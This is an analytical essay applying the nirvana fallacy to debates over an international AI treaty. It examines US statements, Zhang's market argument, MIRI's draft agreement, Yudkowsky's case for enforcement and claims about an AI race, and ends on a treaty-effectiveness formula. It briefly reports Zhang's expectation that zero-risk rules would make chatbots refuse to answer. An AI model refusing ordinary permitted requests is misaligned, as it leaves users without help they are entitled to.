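# Comparing realistic alternatives in debates about international AI governance

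## The error of comparing a real arrangement with an ideal one

Anyone who argues for or against binding international rules on AI development has to compare a future with an agreement to one without. The comparison is misleading if they describe one future as it would probably turn out and the other as it would if everything went well. Economists call this the nirvana fallacy, which means judging a real arrangement deficient because it falls short of an ideal, without showing that a feasible alternative does better.

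Both sides of a debate can make this error. Suppose several governments propose a treaty that bars developers from training AI systems above a fixed size until international inspectors have approved their safety plans. An advocate says that every major power would join, that inspectors would catch any cheating, and that without the treaty companies and armies will race ahead unrestrained. A skeptic answers that the inspectorate would be slow and some members would cheat. The skeptic would rather leave the matter to developers, because customers will abandon any company whose systems prove unsafe. The advocate compares an idealized treaty, which every major power joins and obeys, with a race baseline, a world of competition with little or no restraint. The skeptic describes a believable treaty but compares it with an idealized market, in which competition and reputation correct every safety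 failure. Neither compares the treaty that would probably exist with the world that would probably exist without it.

An international AI regime is a set of rules on AI agreed between states, along with any bodies, monitoring and penalties that support them. A baseline is the situation a proposal is compared with. The no-treaty baseline is what would probably happen without a binding international agreement, including the national laws and export controls that governments would adopt anyway and the smaller coalitions they would form. Proposals for a regime usually concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Many would limit or track compute, the chips and processing capacity used to train and run those systems.

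### Demsetz against Arrow

The American economist Harold Demsetz gave the error its name in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), where he contrasted a "nirvana" approach to policy with a "comparative institution" approach (the passage is reproduced on the economics blog Conversable Economist). An economist who takes the nirvana approach treats the choice as one "between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement", and concludes from any discrepancy between them that the existing arrangement is inefficient. An economist who takes the comparative approach asks which of several real arrangements copes best with the problem. Demsetz still allowed analysts to use an ideal as a measuring standard, provided that they apply it to every practical option and pick the one that falls least short.

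He was criticizing Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which examined whether perfect competition leads to the right amount of invention. Arrow treated invention as the production of information and found three obstacles. Inventors cannot fully shift their risks to others. They cannot capture all the value of their discoveries, since using information tends to reveal it and other inventors build on it. And because information costs little to pass on once it exists, any price on it shuts out people who could have used it. Arrow concluded that a free enterprise economy would underinvest in research "as compared with an ideal", and that optimal allocation would require finance from government or some other agency outside the profit system.

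Demsetz accepted that markets fall short of the ideal but objected to concluding that government would therefore do better. In a passage that the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes, he wrote that nobody can learn whether that is true "solely by examining the free enterprise solution", so the economist has to examine the government solution too.

The charge is a little unfair to the paper as a whole. In his last pages Arrow discussed how officials would decide how much public money to spend, and how they would keep researchers efficient when payment is based on cost instead of results. He also cited the economist Charles Hitch's view that governments tend to avoid risky inventions and centralize too much. According to the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank in Canada, Demsetz acknowledged this discussion but complained that it never led Arrow to reconsider his verdict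 on the market. The complaint is reasonable, because Arrow had worked out what an ideal would require but had not shown that real governments would come closer to it than real firms.

### Three fallacies

Demsetz thought that people who take the nirvana approach easily make three further mistakes. The first is to assume that the grass is greener on the other side of the fence, and so prefer an alternative because nobody has looked at it closely. The economist George Stigler illustrated this with a story, which a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission retold in the speech *Alligators in Nirvana*. A judge at an opera competition hears the first singer make mistakes and immediately gives the prize to the second, whose unheard aria might have been worse.

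An advocate of an AI treaty makes this error by listing the safety tests that companies skipped and concluding that an international agency should approve new systems. The advocate has not asked who would staff the agency, how fast it would work, or whether its members would let it refuse a powerful state's project. A defender of the market makes the same error by listing the delays and broken promises of past treaty bodies and concluding that developers should regulate themselves, without looking at how developers behave when safety measures reduce their sales.

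The fallacy of the free lunch is treating a remedy as costless. Arrow described an ideal economy with a market in "commodity-options", contracts to deliver a good only if some uncertain event occurs, such as good rain. If people could trade such contracts for every contingency, each risk would end up with whoever was most willing to bear it. Real economies lack these markets, and Arrow counted their absence as a shortfall. Demsetz, as the Fraser Institute recounts, replied that a market costs something to run, and that if the cost exceeds the benefit, its absence wastes nothing. He said the same of insurance, which stays incomplete because insured people take less care. Similarly, nobody calls mining companies inefficient for leaving some iron ore in the ground when it costs too much to extract.

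In the AI debate, a treaty advocate who wants inspectors in every large data center may count the violations they would find but overlook the inspectors' salaries, the exposure of trade and military secrets, and delays to harmless projects. A market enthusiast who expects buyers to choose safe systems may forget that somebody has to pay for the tests that show which systems are safe. Without those tests, buyers learn which systems are unsafe from accidents.

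Demsetz's reply to Arrow is weak here because he only supposed that commodity-options would cost more than they were worth. The Fraser Institute goes further and calls their absence "a market success", arguing that markets eliminate whatever costs more than its value. This reasoning assumes an idealized market, even though the same chapter warns against ideals. The inference is weaker still for frontier AI. A person who goes without insurance bears most of the resulting loss, so an observer can learn something from the decision not to buy. But a dangerous AI system may injure people who had no part in building, selling or buying it, so an observer can learn little from the absence of a safeguard about whether the safeguard was worth its cost.

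Demsetz called the third mistake the "people could be different" fallacy: blaming an institution for failing to produce results that only people with other motives could deliver. Arrow had argued that markets fall short of the optimum partly because people are averse to risk and the insured are careless. Demsetz answered that an efficient arrangement has to suit people as they are. According to the Fraser Institute, he applied the point to governments too, since officials dislike risk as much as anyone and politicians fear losing office. He thought a better postal service was technically possible and economically promising, and blamed its absence on politicians' reluctance to make changes that might lead to layoffs.

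A treaty proposal contains this fallacy if it depends on rival governments reporting their own secret military projects because they signed a promise to. A case for self-regulation contains it if it depends on executives holding back a profitable system because of a small chance that it will harm strangers. Some officials and executives do behave that well, but a plan that needs nearly all of them to do so is unrealistic.

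Demsetz did not always follow his own rule. In *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, a 2013 law journal article, Cole pointed to a paper on the origins of property rights that Demsetz had published two years before his attack on Arrow. The paper compared communal hunting grounds with private property. Demsetz dwelt on the cost of getting the community to agree on limits to hunting, and imagined a tribe in which every member had to consent and could hold out for better terms. He did not estimate the cost of turning the common land into private holdings. Cole considered this a perfect example of the nirvana approach. He added in a footnote that Demsetz's conclusions about private ownership could still be right, but that the analysis was too thin to support them.

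The criticism does not undermine the 1969 distinction, which Cole himself relies on. It shows how easily an author who knows the rule counts the costs of change on only one side. Participants in the AI debate are tempted to do the same, because the expense of negotiating and policing a treaty is easy to picture, while the expense of managing the same dangers through dozens of national laws and company policies is not added up in one place.

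### Williamson's test of remediableness

Oliver Williamson, an American economist who shared the Nobel Prize in 2009, turned the comparison into a test he called the remediableness criterion. In the online text of his Nobel lecture, Williamson (2018) treats an existing arrangement as efficient unless someone can describe a better, feasible alternative that people could put in place with an expected net gain. He meant the test to correct a bias among policy analysts, who had a concept of market failure but no matching concept for the failures of public bodies, and so tended to prescribe regulation as if regulators worked without friction.

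The feasibility requirement excludes frictionless options in any sector, since every arrangement that people can build has flaws. The implementation requirement adds the drawbacks of moving from the present arrangement to the new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts could score outcomes on a single scale and gave a probable AI treaty 55 points and the no-treaty baseline 45. The treaty scores 10 points higher, but the proposal still fails if negotiating it, building an inspectorate and bringing in reluctant states would subtract the equivalent of 15 points.

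The philosopher Daniel Shapiro reached a similar standard in *Comparative Institutional Evaluation, or How Not to Do Political Philosophy*, published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians. He complained that political philosophers often conclude that an institution should be abolished just because it is unjust. In his view, an author who proposes a replacement must also specify the mechanism by which it would do less harm, and even then the side effects of the change may outweigh the gain. He warned his fellow libertarians that they tend to idealize their own alternatives. Where an alternative has never existed, he recommended reasoning from similar institutions, as one might predict how free-market health insurance would work from other kinds of insurance. Advocates of a comprehensive treaty on frontier AI are in that position because they have no working example.

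An obvious objection to tests of this kind is that they favor whatever already exists. In the invented example, if states had already built the treaty, its opponents would need to show a gain from abolishing it. They would fail too, since 55 exceeds 45 even before counting the cost of dismantling, so each arrangement passes the test once it is in place. Dow (2021), in *The labor-managed firm, Oliver Williamson, and me*, recalled a dispute with Williamson more than thirty years earlier over worker-controlled firms. Williamson believed that such firms are rare because they are inefficient, while Dow thought that market failures might keep them rare. The lack of an AI treaty has the same two possible explanations. States may have judged that a treaty would not be worth its costs, or each may want one but refuse to move first.

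Williamson's presumption in favor of an existing arrangement no longer holds if the obstacles to a better one are "unfair". He thought that money an incumbent has already sunk into the present system may justify delay, but that predatory conduct and political obstacles with discriminatory origins do not. He admitted that unfair obstacles can persist after they are exposed, and mentioned that the civil rights movement overturned some of them. Because these are examples more than a definition, they give little help to two people who disagree about whether industry lobbying is a fair obstacle to an AI treaty.

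The status quo in AI keeps changing as developers build more capable systems and governments revise their laws. A skeptic of a treaty therefore has to forecast what would happen without one, just as an advocate has to forecast what would happen with one. Feasibility changes too. Governments that reject a proposal one year may accept it after a serious accident, so an analyst who calls a treaty infeasible should say when that judgment applies.

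Some critics deny that they must offer an alternative. Bleeding Heart Libertarians quotes the political theorist Ronald Beiner, who wrote in 1996 that his job was to criticize the prevailing social order and that he need not say what should replace it. Shapiro calls this a "whopping example" of the nirvana fallacy. That seems too harsh, because a critic can show, without knowing the remedy, that present rules leave people exposed to danger, and the fallacy begins only when the critic goes on to recommend a change.

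Ronald Coase, the British economist whose work on the costs of making and enforcing agreements lay behind Demsetz's, took a middle position in a passage that Cole reprints. Coase allowed that thinking about an optimal system may suggest improvements, but he thought its influence was on the whole "pernicious" because it drew economists' attention away from how alternatives would work in practice. He wrote that people choose between social arrangements "which are all more or less failures". On that view, negotiators may still aim at universal membership and perfect verification, and an analyst can report both how far a regime falls short of the ideal and how much it improves on having no treaty. But the analyst should not credit the treaty that governments would sign with the benefits of the one they were aiming at.

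### Why the advocate's error has two parts

Demsetz wrote about people who compare a flawed market with a flawless government. In the imagined exchange, the skeptic does the reverse and compares a flawed treaty with a flawless market. The advocate who promises universal compliance makes the error Demsetz described, but also describes the alternative as worse than it would be, a second error that the term "nirvana" does not fit. Assuming that the alternative is a race leaves out the laws, export controls and coalitions that governments would maintain without any treaty. This makes every proposal look more valuable than it is, even one that the advocate has described honestly.

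On the same invented scale, the realistic treaty scores 55 and the realistic baseline 45, a gain of 10 points. An advocate who compares an idealized treaty scoring 90 with a race baseline scoring 10 claims a gain of 80. Half of the 70-point exaggeration comes from overrating the treaty and half from underrating the baseline. A skeptic who compares the realistic treaty with an idealized market scoring 85 finds it 30 points worse than leaving developers alone, although it is 10 points better than what would happen without it. With other scores, the realistic treaty could be worse than the realistic baseline.

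Advocates can exaggerate a treaty's benefits by overestimating both how well it would work and how bad things would be without it. The record of comparable agreements can correct the first estimate, and evidence of what companies and governments do when no agreement binds them can correct the second. A bleak baseline may be accurate. If companies drop their safety promises under pressure and national laws go unenforced, the world without a treaty may well resemble a race, but advocates have to show this rather than assume it. Skeptics can exaggerate too, by assuming that any AI agency would be as weak as the weakest treaty body on record.

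Both parties also tend to argue as if there were only two options. Hazlett, in *The Nirvana Fallacy in "Hipster Antitrust"*, describes how Demsetz responded to a similar habit in the economics of utilities, where textbooks compared an unregulated monopoly with a regulator who controls its prices. Demsetz pointed to a third option, already tried in some jurisdictions, in which companies compete for the franchise and can bid by committing to long-term prices. The corresponding option for AI might be a partial coalition of states that adopts common rules without every important state joining. A global treaty could be better than no rules and still be a worse choice than a coalition that is easier to build.

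### An earlier dispute about the internet

Hazlett used Demsetz's argument against campaigners who want to break up large technology companies, and Jiawei Zhang has applied it to AI policy. Internet governance offers a closer precedent for the choice between a treaty body and a looser arrangement. Badii, then at the University of Hamburg, wrote a guest post during the debate over who should take charge of the IANA functions, the central records that keep internet names and addresses consistent. The leading candidate was a "multistakeholder" process, in which companies, civil society groups, technical experts and governments share in decisions. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, already worked this way. Critics said the process was slow and expensive and that nobody knew who represented whom. Some added that it made little sense in countries where the government controls most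 organized groups.

Badii answered that the critics were comparing a real process with an ideal one, and that any replacement would have defects of its own. The post also claimed that the multistakeholder process had served the security and stability of the domain name system better than other forms of governance, and that in developing countries it would probably do better than a centralized system that keeps power among a few incumbents.

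A commenter under the post replied that if no real institution is perfect, the United Nations and its treaty-based agencies should not be judged against a multistakeholder ideal either. The commenter also rejected the claim about security, citing spam, cybercrime and mass surveillance, and offered telephony as a more secure alternative. Neither writer offered measurements. The exchange left Badii's general point intact but did not settle which of the two real institutions had the worse defects.

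The commenter also suggested that shared governance works well where everyone gains, as in airline safety, but less clearly where some parties must lose. AI governance includes both kinds of case. Common procedures for reporting accidents could benefit every state that adopts them. A ceiling on compute that freezes one state's lead over another would give the trailing state a reason to stay out or cheat, and a realistic assessment of the treaty would have to include that response.

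## What skeptics and advocates put on each side of the comparison

Officials, legal scholars and AI researchers have published comparisons between international rules on AI and some alternative. Several of these comparisons describe one side more favorably than the other. A few selected texts can show that people make this error, but not how common it is.

### The American rejection of global governance

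Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke at a UN Security Council debate on AI and international security on 24 September 2025. He said the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as NBC News reported in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. According to the UN transcript, he said a flourishing future depended on free and responsible citizens, sovereign nations and "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen". He warned that overregulation encourages centralization and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest".

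Kratsios therefore compared prudent statesmen with an overbearing world bureaucracy. The UN had created no such bureaucracy. The General Assembly had recently set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue first met the day after his speech, and the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* described that meeting as an opportunity for member states to express their views. Some speakers in the Security Council wanted more. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for global norms that would hold states and companies accountable, and Pakistan's defense minister wanted to prohibit applications without meaningful human control. Even those proposals would have left most AI development under national control.

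Panama's representative, who supported common rules, made the opposite mistake at the same meeting, saying that if governments did not act, those who put "profit over justice, and power over peace" would fill the gaps. That is a worst-case baseline, because governments with more ordinary motives were already filling some of the gaps. The French representative, for instance, told the Council that France was applying the European Union's AI regulation.

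Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, repeated the rejection but said more about what the United States wanted instead. He favored updating existing rules sector by sector, and said the administration was helping legislators build a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property. He also announced an initiative on industry-led standards for AI agents and several programs to help developing countries pay for American systems. A government could carry out all of these policies, so they form a more believable no-treaty baseline than the one he gave at the UN.

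Kratsios's account of the alternative was still lopsided. He told the other delegations that they need not join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". This leaves out agreements with modest effects, such as a common procedure for reporting accidents. He also compared AI with nuclear power, which he said had failed to fulfill its promise for decades. The comparison points to a real risk, since strict rules can deprive people of a useful technology. But he did not estimate that loss for AI or discuss which dangers his sector-by-sector rules might miss.

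*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, notes that American export policy aims at worldwide adoption of US technologies, standards and governance models. The United States was therefore offering other countries shared rules, which they would acquire along with the products. Both speeches obscured this, and neither addressed whether rules that spread through sales would cover dangers to people who never bought the product.

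### Zhang's case against regulators

Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, accused AI policymakers of all three of Demsetz's fallacies. Zhang, a legal researcher at the Technical University of Munich, writes about regulation in general and national rules in particular, so his argument applies to treaties only by extension.

Zhang finds the greener-grass fallacy in proposals for licensing, audits and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products. He says supporters of these measures point to the profit motive of AI companies without showing that officials would manage the risks any better. He doubts they would, because governments lack technical expertise, handle information poorly and respond slowly to change. His example of the free-lunch fallacy is Article 4 of China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI, which he reads as a zero-risk standard. He expects it to make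 companies so nervous that their chatbots refuse to answer, which would hurt consumers. He finds the "people could be different" fallacy in a proposal to give language models a legal duty to tell the truth, since people speak carelessly too. He also complains that some rules require machines to give explanations that nobody expects from human decision-makers.

Most of these are reasonable questions to put to a regulator. Zhang then claims that, under sufficient market forces, AI companies will keep reducing the risks of their systems "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". The only support he cites is his own earlier article about competition and chatbot output. He does not ask what companies do when a safety measure would delay a product, or when the people at risk are not customers. His first recommendation to policymakers is to compare a proposal with the status quo and consider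 the strengths and weaknesses of both. His own comparison is incomplete by that standard, because he lists several weaknesses of governments but, for companies, little beyond the fact that they seek profit.

Zhang says self-regulation "sometimes" works, especially when users can see the improvement and the public wants it. In one of his examples, Google trained its Gemini chatbot to be more inclusive, and it produced pictures of a female pope and black Vikings. Anyone could see the mistake, so competition and ridicule gave Google a reason to fix it. An ordinary user cannot see whether a system would help somebody build a biological weapon, or whether thieves could copy it from the developer's servers. Market pressure is therefore weaker against the dangers that treaty proposals usually address than against embarrassing output. Zhang uses the Gemini case as a warning about human intervention,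 but the people who intervened worked for Google, so the case also counts against self-regulation.

Zhang also advises policymakers to compare a world with AI to the real world, in which "risks are everywhere" and people live well despite them. That comparison is sensible for the problems he mentions, such as bias, misinformation, data leaks and opaque decisions, because they all existed before AI. It is less useful for a new danger that could kill very large numbers of people, because nobody knows whether societies could live well with it.

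He says he is criticizing how people reason, not the conclusion of any particular proposal. The same distinction should apply to criticism of his paper. Competition may turn out to control some AI risks better than licensing would, but his paper does not establish this.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, have been more open about the drawbacks of the option they prefer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. They believe companies will probably build superintelligence before anyone solves the alignment problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend,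 and that human extinction would be a plausible result.

The United States and China would lead the coalition. The draft measures a training run by the number of calculations it requires, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Members would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs would need no permission. Inspectors would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. If a state defied the ban, they would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its project by other means.

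Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their proposal in the introduction. The world would give up some benefits of more capable AI, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections might leak sensitive information, industry and financial markets would lose money, and the new powers could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because "the alternative of racing towards ASI poses even greater risks" (ASI means artificial superintelligence). They kept both the list and the comparison in the version they presented at a 2026 conference.

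Their description of the treaty is fairly realistic. They say that the political will for it does not exist, that a secret state project or a country outside the agreement could defeat it, and that the success of its safeguards is hard to predict. They also report that the number of operations needed to train a system to a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year, which could quickly weaken the treaty. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed limit of 10²⁴. If the research restrictions failed completely and the trend continued, a developer could match that model within the limit after about 15 months. After four years, 10²⁴ FLOP would accomplish what takes about 8×10²⁵ today. Members would have to keep lowering the limit or enforce the research ban well, and the treaty's value depends on how well they would do so.

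The other side of the comparison gets less careful treatment. Scher and colleagues do mention rival strategies, as does the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. Governments could license developers, help defenders prepare, build advanced AI in a joint international project, or race ahead while holding rivals back. Scher and colleagues also estimate what narrower pauses would achieve. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

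Having named these options, they judge them by a stricter standard than they apply to their own proposal. They concede that a pause of about five years "might reduce risk substantially compared to the current race", but object that it might not be enough. They admit that the full agreement might not be enough either, but they compare it with a race while comparing the shorter pause with complete safety, which makes the full agreement look better. If they judged both by the same standard, they would ask whether the extra safety of a halt lasting decades justifies the extra cost and the lower chance that states would accept it. The answer could still favor the long halt, but the authors would need to argue for it.

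A similar problem affects their remark that a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They compare the world without a treaty to a standard of tolerable risk, like those regulators apply to nuclear power. Demsetz accepted such comparisons as long as the analyst applies the standard to every option. If, to use invented numbers, the risk were 10 percent without the agreement and 4 percent with it, both would be intolerable by nuclear safety standards, but the agreement would still remove six percentage points of risk. Scher and colleagues don't estimate the risk that would remain under their agreement.

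They do compare two flawed worlds when they discuss authoritarianism. The treaty would let governments monitor chips and track researchers. Without it, they say, a private company might build a superintelligence that obeys its owners, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control. This is a proper comparison, but it assumes minimal public oversight of the company, and a no-treaty baseline should include whatever laws governments had passed by then.

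The draft also depends on a change of mind, since Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once they understand the dangers. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the same reasoning under *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* It argues that if most of the world understood the threat, rogue states would have much less reason to cheat, because "they don't want to die either". Governments that frightened would also act differently without a treaty, perhaps by imposing strict licensing at home, seizing dangerous projects or slowing their own military programs. A treaty among alarmed governments should therefore be compared with a world of equally alarmed governments that have failed to agree, but the draft compares it with a race that reflects how governments behave now. Scher and colleagues could answer that national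 caution achieves little when one reckless developer anywhere can endanger everyone. If so, the value of the treaty depends on how many reckless developers would remain once most governments were afraid.

### Universal enforcement and selective compliance

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026), who co-founded MIRI, defended the same kind of treaty but presented a starker choice. He thinks any partial measure would fail, so a ban has to work everywhere. In his view, a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people even in a city that had banned data centers. He writes that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, not reduce the number of deaths by 5 percent.

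He admits that some treaties go unenforced and says that this one must be "the actually-enforced sort". If North Korea built an unmonitored data center and diplomacy failed, he would have other states destroy it with conventional weapons, even at some risk of a nuclear response, which he considers unlikely.

Yudkowsky is more open than most advocates about what a treaty would demand, but listing the conditions it would need in order to work doesn't show how likely states are to meet them. He compares an idealized treaty, enforced everywhere, with a worst case in which everyone dies. If his view of superintelligence is right, even a small chance of obtaining such a treaty might justify the effort. The size of that chance still matters, because people could put the same effort into something else, and a failed attempt could leave a weaker agreement with different effects.

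Some people who share his fear of superintelligence think that a weaker agreement would be worse than none. They argue that careful developers would obey it and drop out, leaving AI development to the least scrupulous governments. Authoritarian states would cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it kept a secret bioweapons program after joining the treaty banning them. These critics also consider chips much harder to police than enriched uranium. A determined state could spread AI training over ordinary servers in many places, and better algorithms would reduce its need for specialized chips. They add that leaders on both sides of the Cold War expected to lose a nuclear war, whereas leaders today may expect to win a contest over AI.

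This argument at least compares an imperfect treaty with no treaty, but it includes little about what would happen without one. Authoritarian programs would still continue, and they could buy chips and hire researchers openly. A treaty that careful developers obey is worse than none only if the harm from losing their work outweighs the benefit of slowing down those who cheat.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful company would build the first superintelligence in four years if unrestrained. A secret state program would need six years without a treaty and nine with one, because the treaty would force it to smuggle chips and hide its buildings. The treaty would then delay superintelligence by five years but put it in worse hands. Someone who trusts the company to control its system in four years should prefer no treaty, while someone who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence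 that soon should prefer the five extra years. The critics who make this argument tend to agree that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be catastrophic whoever built it, and on that view it matters less who builds it first. Their case is stronger if a cruel government might succeed in controlling one, since some of them think permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction.

Defenders of a treaty reply that imperfect compliance does not make a law worthless, since domestic laws change behavior even when police enforce them unevenly. They also note that North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon 21 years after signing the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. This suggests that the treaty may have slowed the country down, although the dates alone don't show whether the delay was due to the treaty, poverty or technical difficulty. Defenders also doubt that a state could replace a large cluster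 of AI chips with scattered ordinary processors without using so many that others would notice, but they have not worked out how many it would need.

Advocates are less convincing on how much time a flawed treaty would buy. Some claim at least a decade, because they think China would take that long to catch up if the United States stopped. Scher and colleagues, who want a treaty themselves, estimate that a Chinese company would need about six months to reach the present American frontier. Building a superintelligence from there could take much longer, but then the estimate of a decade depends on how hard the remaining research is, not on how far behind China is.

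The most useful reply to critics is that a treaty could have a terrible side effect and still do more good than harm. For example, it might raise the chance of a lasting dictatorship by one percentage point but lower the chance of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI by five. Defenders also ask what the critics would do instead. The usual answer is a wider search for solutions and much more technical safety research. That could have side effects too. Training language models on human feedback began partly as safety work and helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Critics who recommend more research should therefore examine its likely results as skeptically as they examine those of treaties.

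A cruder form of the objection replaces the proposal with a worse one. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that the United States and China slow down together under monitoring, and his opponent keeps answering that China will race ahead during a unilateral pause. The dialogue is fictional, so it illustrates the mistake but doesn't prove that a real opponent has made it. The argument about authoritarian cheating avoids the mistake because it gives a reason why a joint pause might become unilateral.

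### Whether there is a race

MIRI's researchers want to stop AI development because of the race toward superintelligence, while American politicians cite a race with China as a reason not to slow down. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples from the politicians. Vice President Vance warned that pausing AI for safety's sake could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Senators from both parties have used similar language, and an industry lobbyist invoked the race to support a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by American states.

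The word "race" can mean that developers and governments are hurrying and taking risks to get ahead of one another. It can also mean that whoever gets ahead will win a large and lasting advantage. Both claims could be true, but rivals could also wear themselves out competing for an advantage that does not exist.

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, mainly argue that the United States could not permanently win an AI race short of conquering or crippling China, because the competition has no finish line and knowledge leaks to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It kept its methods quiet, but the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Companies also train their models on the output of their competitors' models. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude,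 reported that three Chinese companies had done this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. On this evidence, a leader that speeds up may also speed up its followers.

They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute this to the factories, capital and practical know-how involved, which are harder to copy than an algorithm. The explanation is plausible, but AI development also depends on chips and power stations, so part of a lead in AI could last longer than the DeepSeek episode suggests. That episode also concerns a product on public sale, so it is weaker evidence of how fast a rival could copy a system kept secret.

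The hardest case for them is an AI system that can improve itself, because its owner's lead might grow before anyone could catch up. They reply that technologies usually run into diminishing returns and that hardware and electricity would become the limits. They suggest that China may have the advantage in electricity because it is adding generating capacity quickly and leads in making solar panels. These arguments give reasons to doubt that the lead would keep growing, but they don't prove that it wouldn't. They concede that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but they call building it before solving alignment "collective suicide with extra steps". They agree with MIRI that the race is dangerous because superintelligence could destroy whoever builds it first.

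Arbel and Tokson do not deny that people are racing, but they fear that belief in the race is self-fulfilling, because each country takes the other's investment as a threat and responds with more of its own, until both are less secure. Without that belief, they expect developers to balance safety and profit more carefully, if only to avoid liability. This baseline is optimistic, since commercial rivalry would remain and they do not show that courts would hold developers liable often enough to change their conduct. Their assumption resembles Zhang's confidence in market forces, although they also want regulation.

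Public statements by China and Russia are weak evidence of what either would do under a treaty. At the Security Council, China's executive vice foreign minister asked the major powers to prevent an arms race in military AI and wanted the UN to play the central role in governance. He also demanded an end to technological barriers, but did not offer to limit China's own development of frontier AI. Russia's representative said that a race without matching efforts on safety could pose an existential risk, but he objected to the Security Council taking up the subject and to summits that excluded most developing countries. The speeches do show that both governments find it useful to oppose a race in public.

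The evidence that knowledge spreads quickly creates problems for both camps. If China can match an American advance within months, the United States gains little by cutting corners to stay ahead, and the argument against slowing down is much weaker. But if the United States paused, a fast follower would soon overtake it, which supports MIRI's view that a halt needs many members. The follower might then slow down too, because it would have nobody left to copy. How much it would slow is unknown, and the six-month estimate covers only the time needed to reach the current frontier.

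Advocates also need to say which race their treaty would end. The rush to develop AI comes partly from rivalry between states, which no government can end alone, and partly from competition among American companies, which Congress could restrain without a treaty if it accepted the effect on the companies' position abroad. Advocates who attribute all of the danger to the lack of an international agreement credit the treaty with benefits that national law might supply.

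| Source | Option defended | Alternative named |
|---|---|---|
| Kratsios at the UN, 2025 (United Nations transcript) | National sovereignty and the spread of American AI. **Idealized:** relies on prudent statesmen. | Centralized global control. **Worst-case:** far beyond the UN's forum and scientific panel. |
| Kratsios in India, 2026 | Sector-by-sector national rules and American exports. **Partly realistic:** names workable policies but few of their failures. | International efforts that are symbolic or destroy self-determination. **Worst-case:** omits modest agreements. |
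| Zhang | Careful comparison, with a preference for market pressure. **Idealized:** companies reduce risks automatically. | Licensing, audits and zero-risk rules. **Partly realistic:** names likely failures of government but few benefits. |
| Scher and colleagues | A verified global halt led by the United States and China. **Mostly realistic:** lists costs and ways to fail, but assumes alarmed governments. | Racing to superintelligence. **Worst-case:** mentions milder options but rejects them for falling short of safety. |
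| Yudkowsky | A ban enforced everywhere, by airstrike if necessary. **Idealized:** assumes universal enforcement, though it admits the risk of war. | Human extinction. **Worst-case.** |
| The argument that a flawed treaty is worse than none | More safety research and a wider search for solutions. **Too vague to classify.** | A treaty that careful developers obey and authoritarian states evade. **Worst-case, but possible.** |
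| Arbel and Tokson | Ordinary regulation and cooperation on safety. **Somewhat idealized:** expects more careful developers once officials stop talking of a race. | A race for dominance over China. **Partly realistic** about copying, **worst-case** about war and extinction. |

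## Formal models of how the baseline changes the verdict

Kratsios, Zhang and MIRI's researchers disagree about both what a treaty could do and what would happen without one. Simple arithmetic can show how much the verdict on a treaty depends on the second disagreement. Political scientists have a formula for judging environmental treaties that makes the comparison with the no-treaty outcome explicit, and economists have built models of AI races that derive that outcome from stated assumptions.

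### The Oslo-Potsdam measure

The formula takes its name, the Oslo-Potsdam solution, from the cities where its authors worked. Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000), combined three quantities on one scale, such as the percentage by which countries cut their emissions. Actual performance (AP) is what countries achieve with the regime. The no-regime outcome (NR) is what they would have achieved without it, and the collective optimum (CO) is what they would achieve under a perfect regime. The effectiveness score is

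E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

The score is the improvement that the regime caused divided by the improvement that a perfect regime would have caused. It is 0 if the regime made no difference and 1 if the regime did as well as a perfect one would have.

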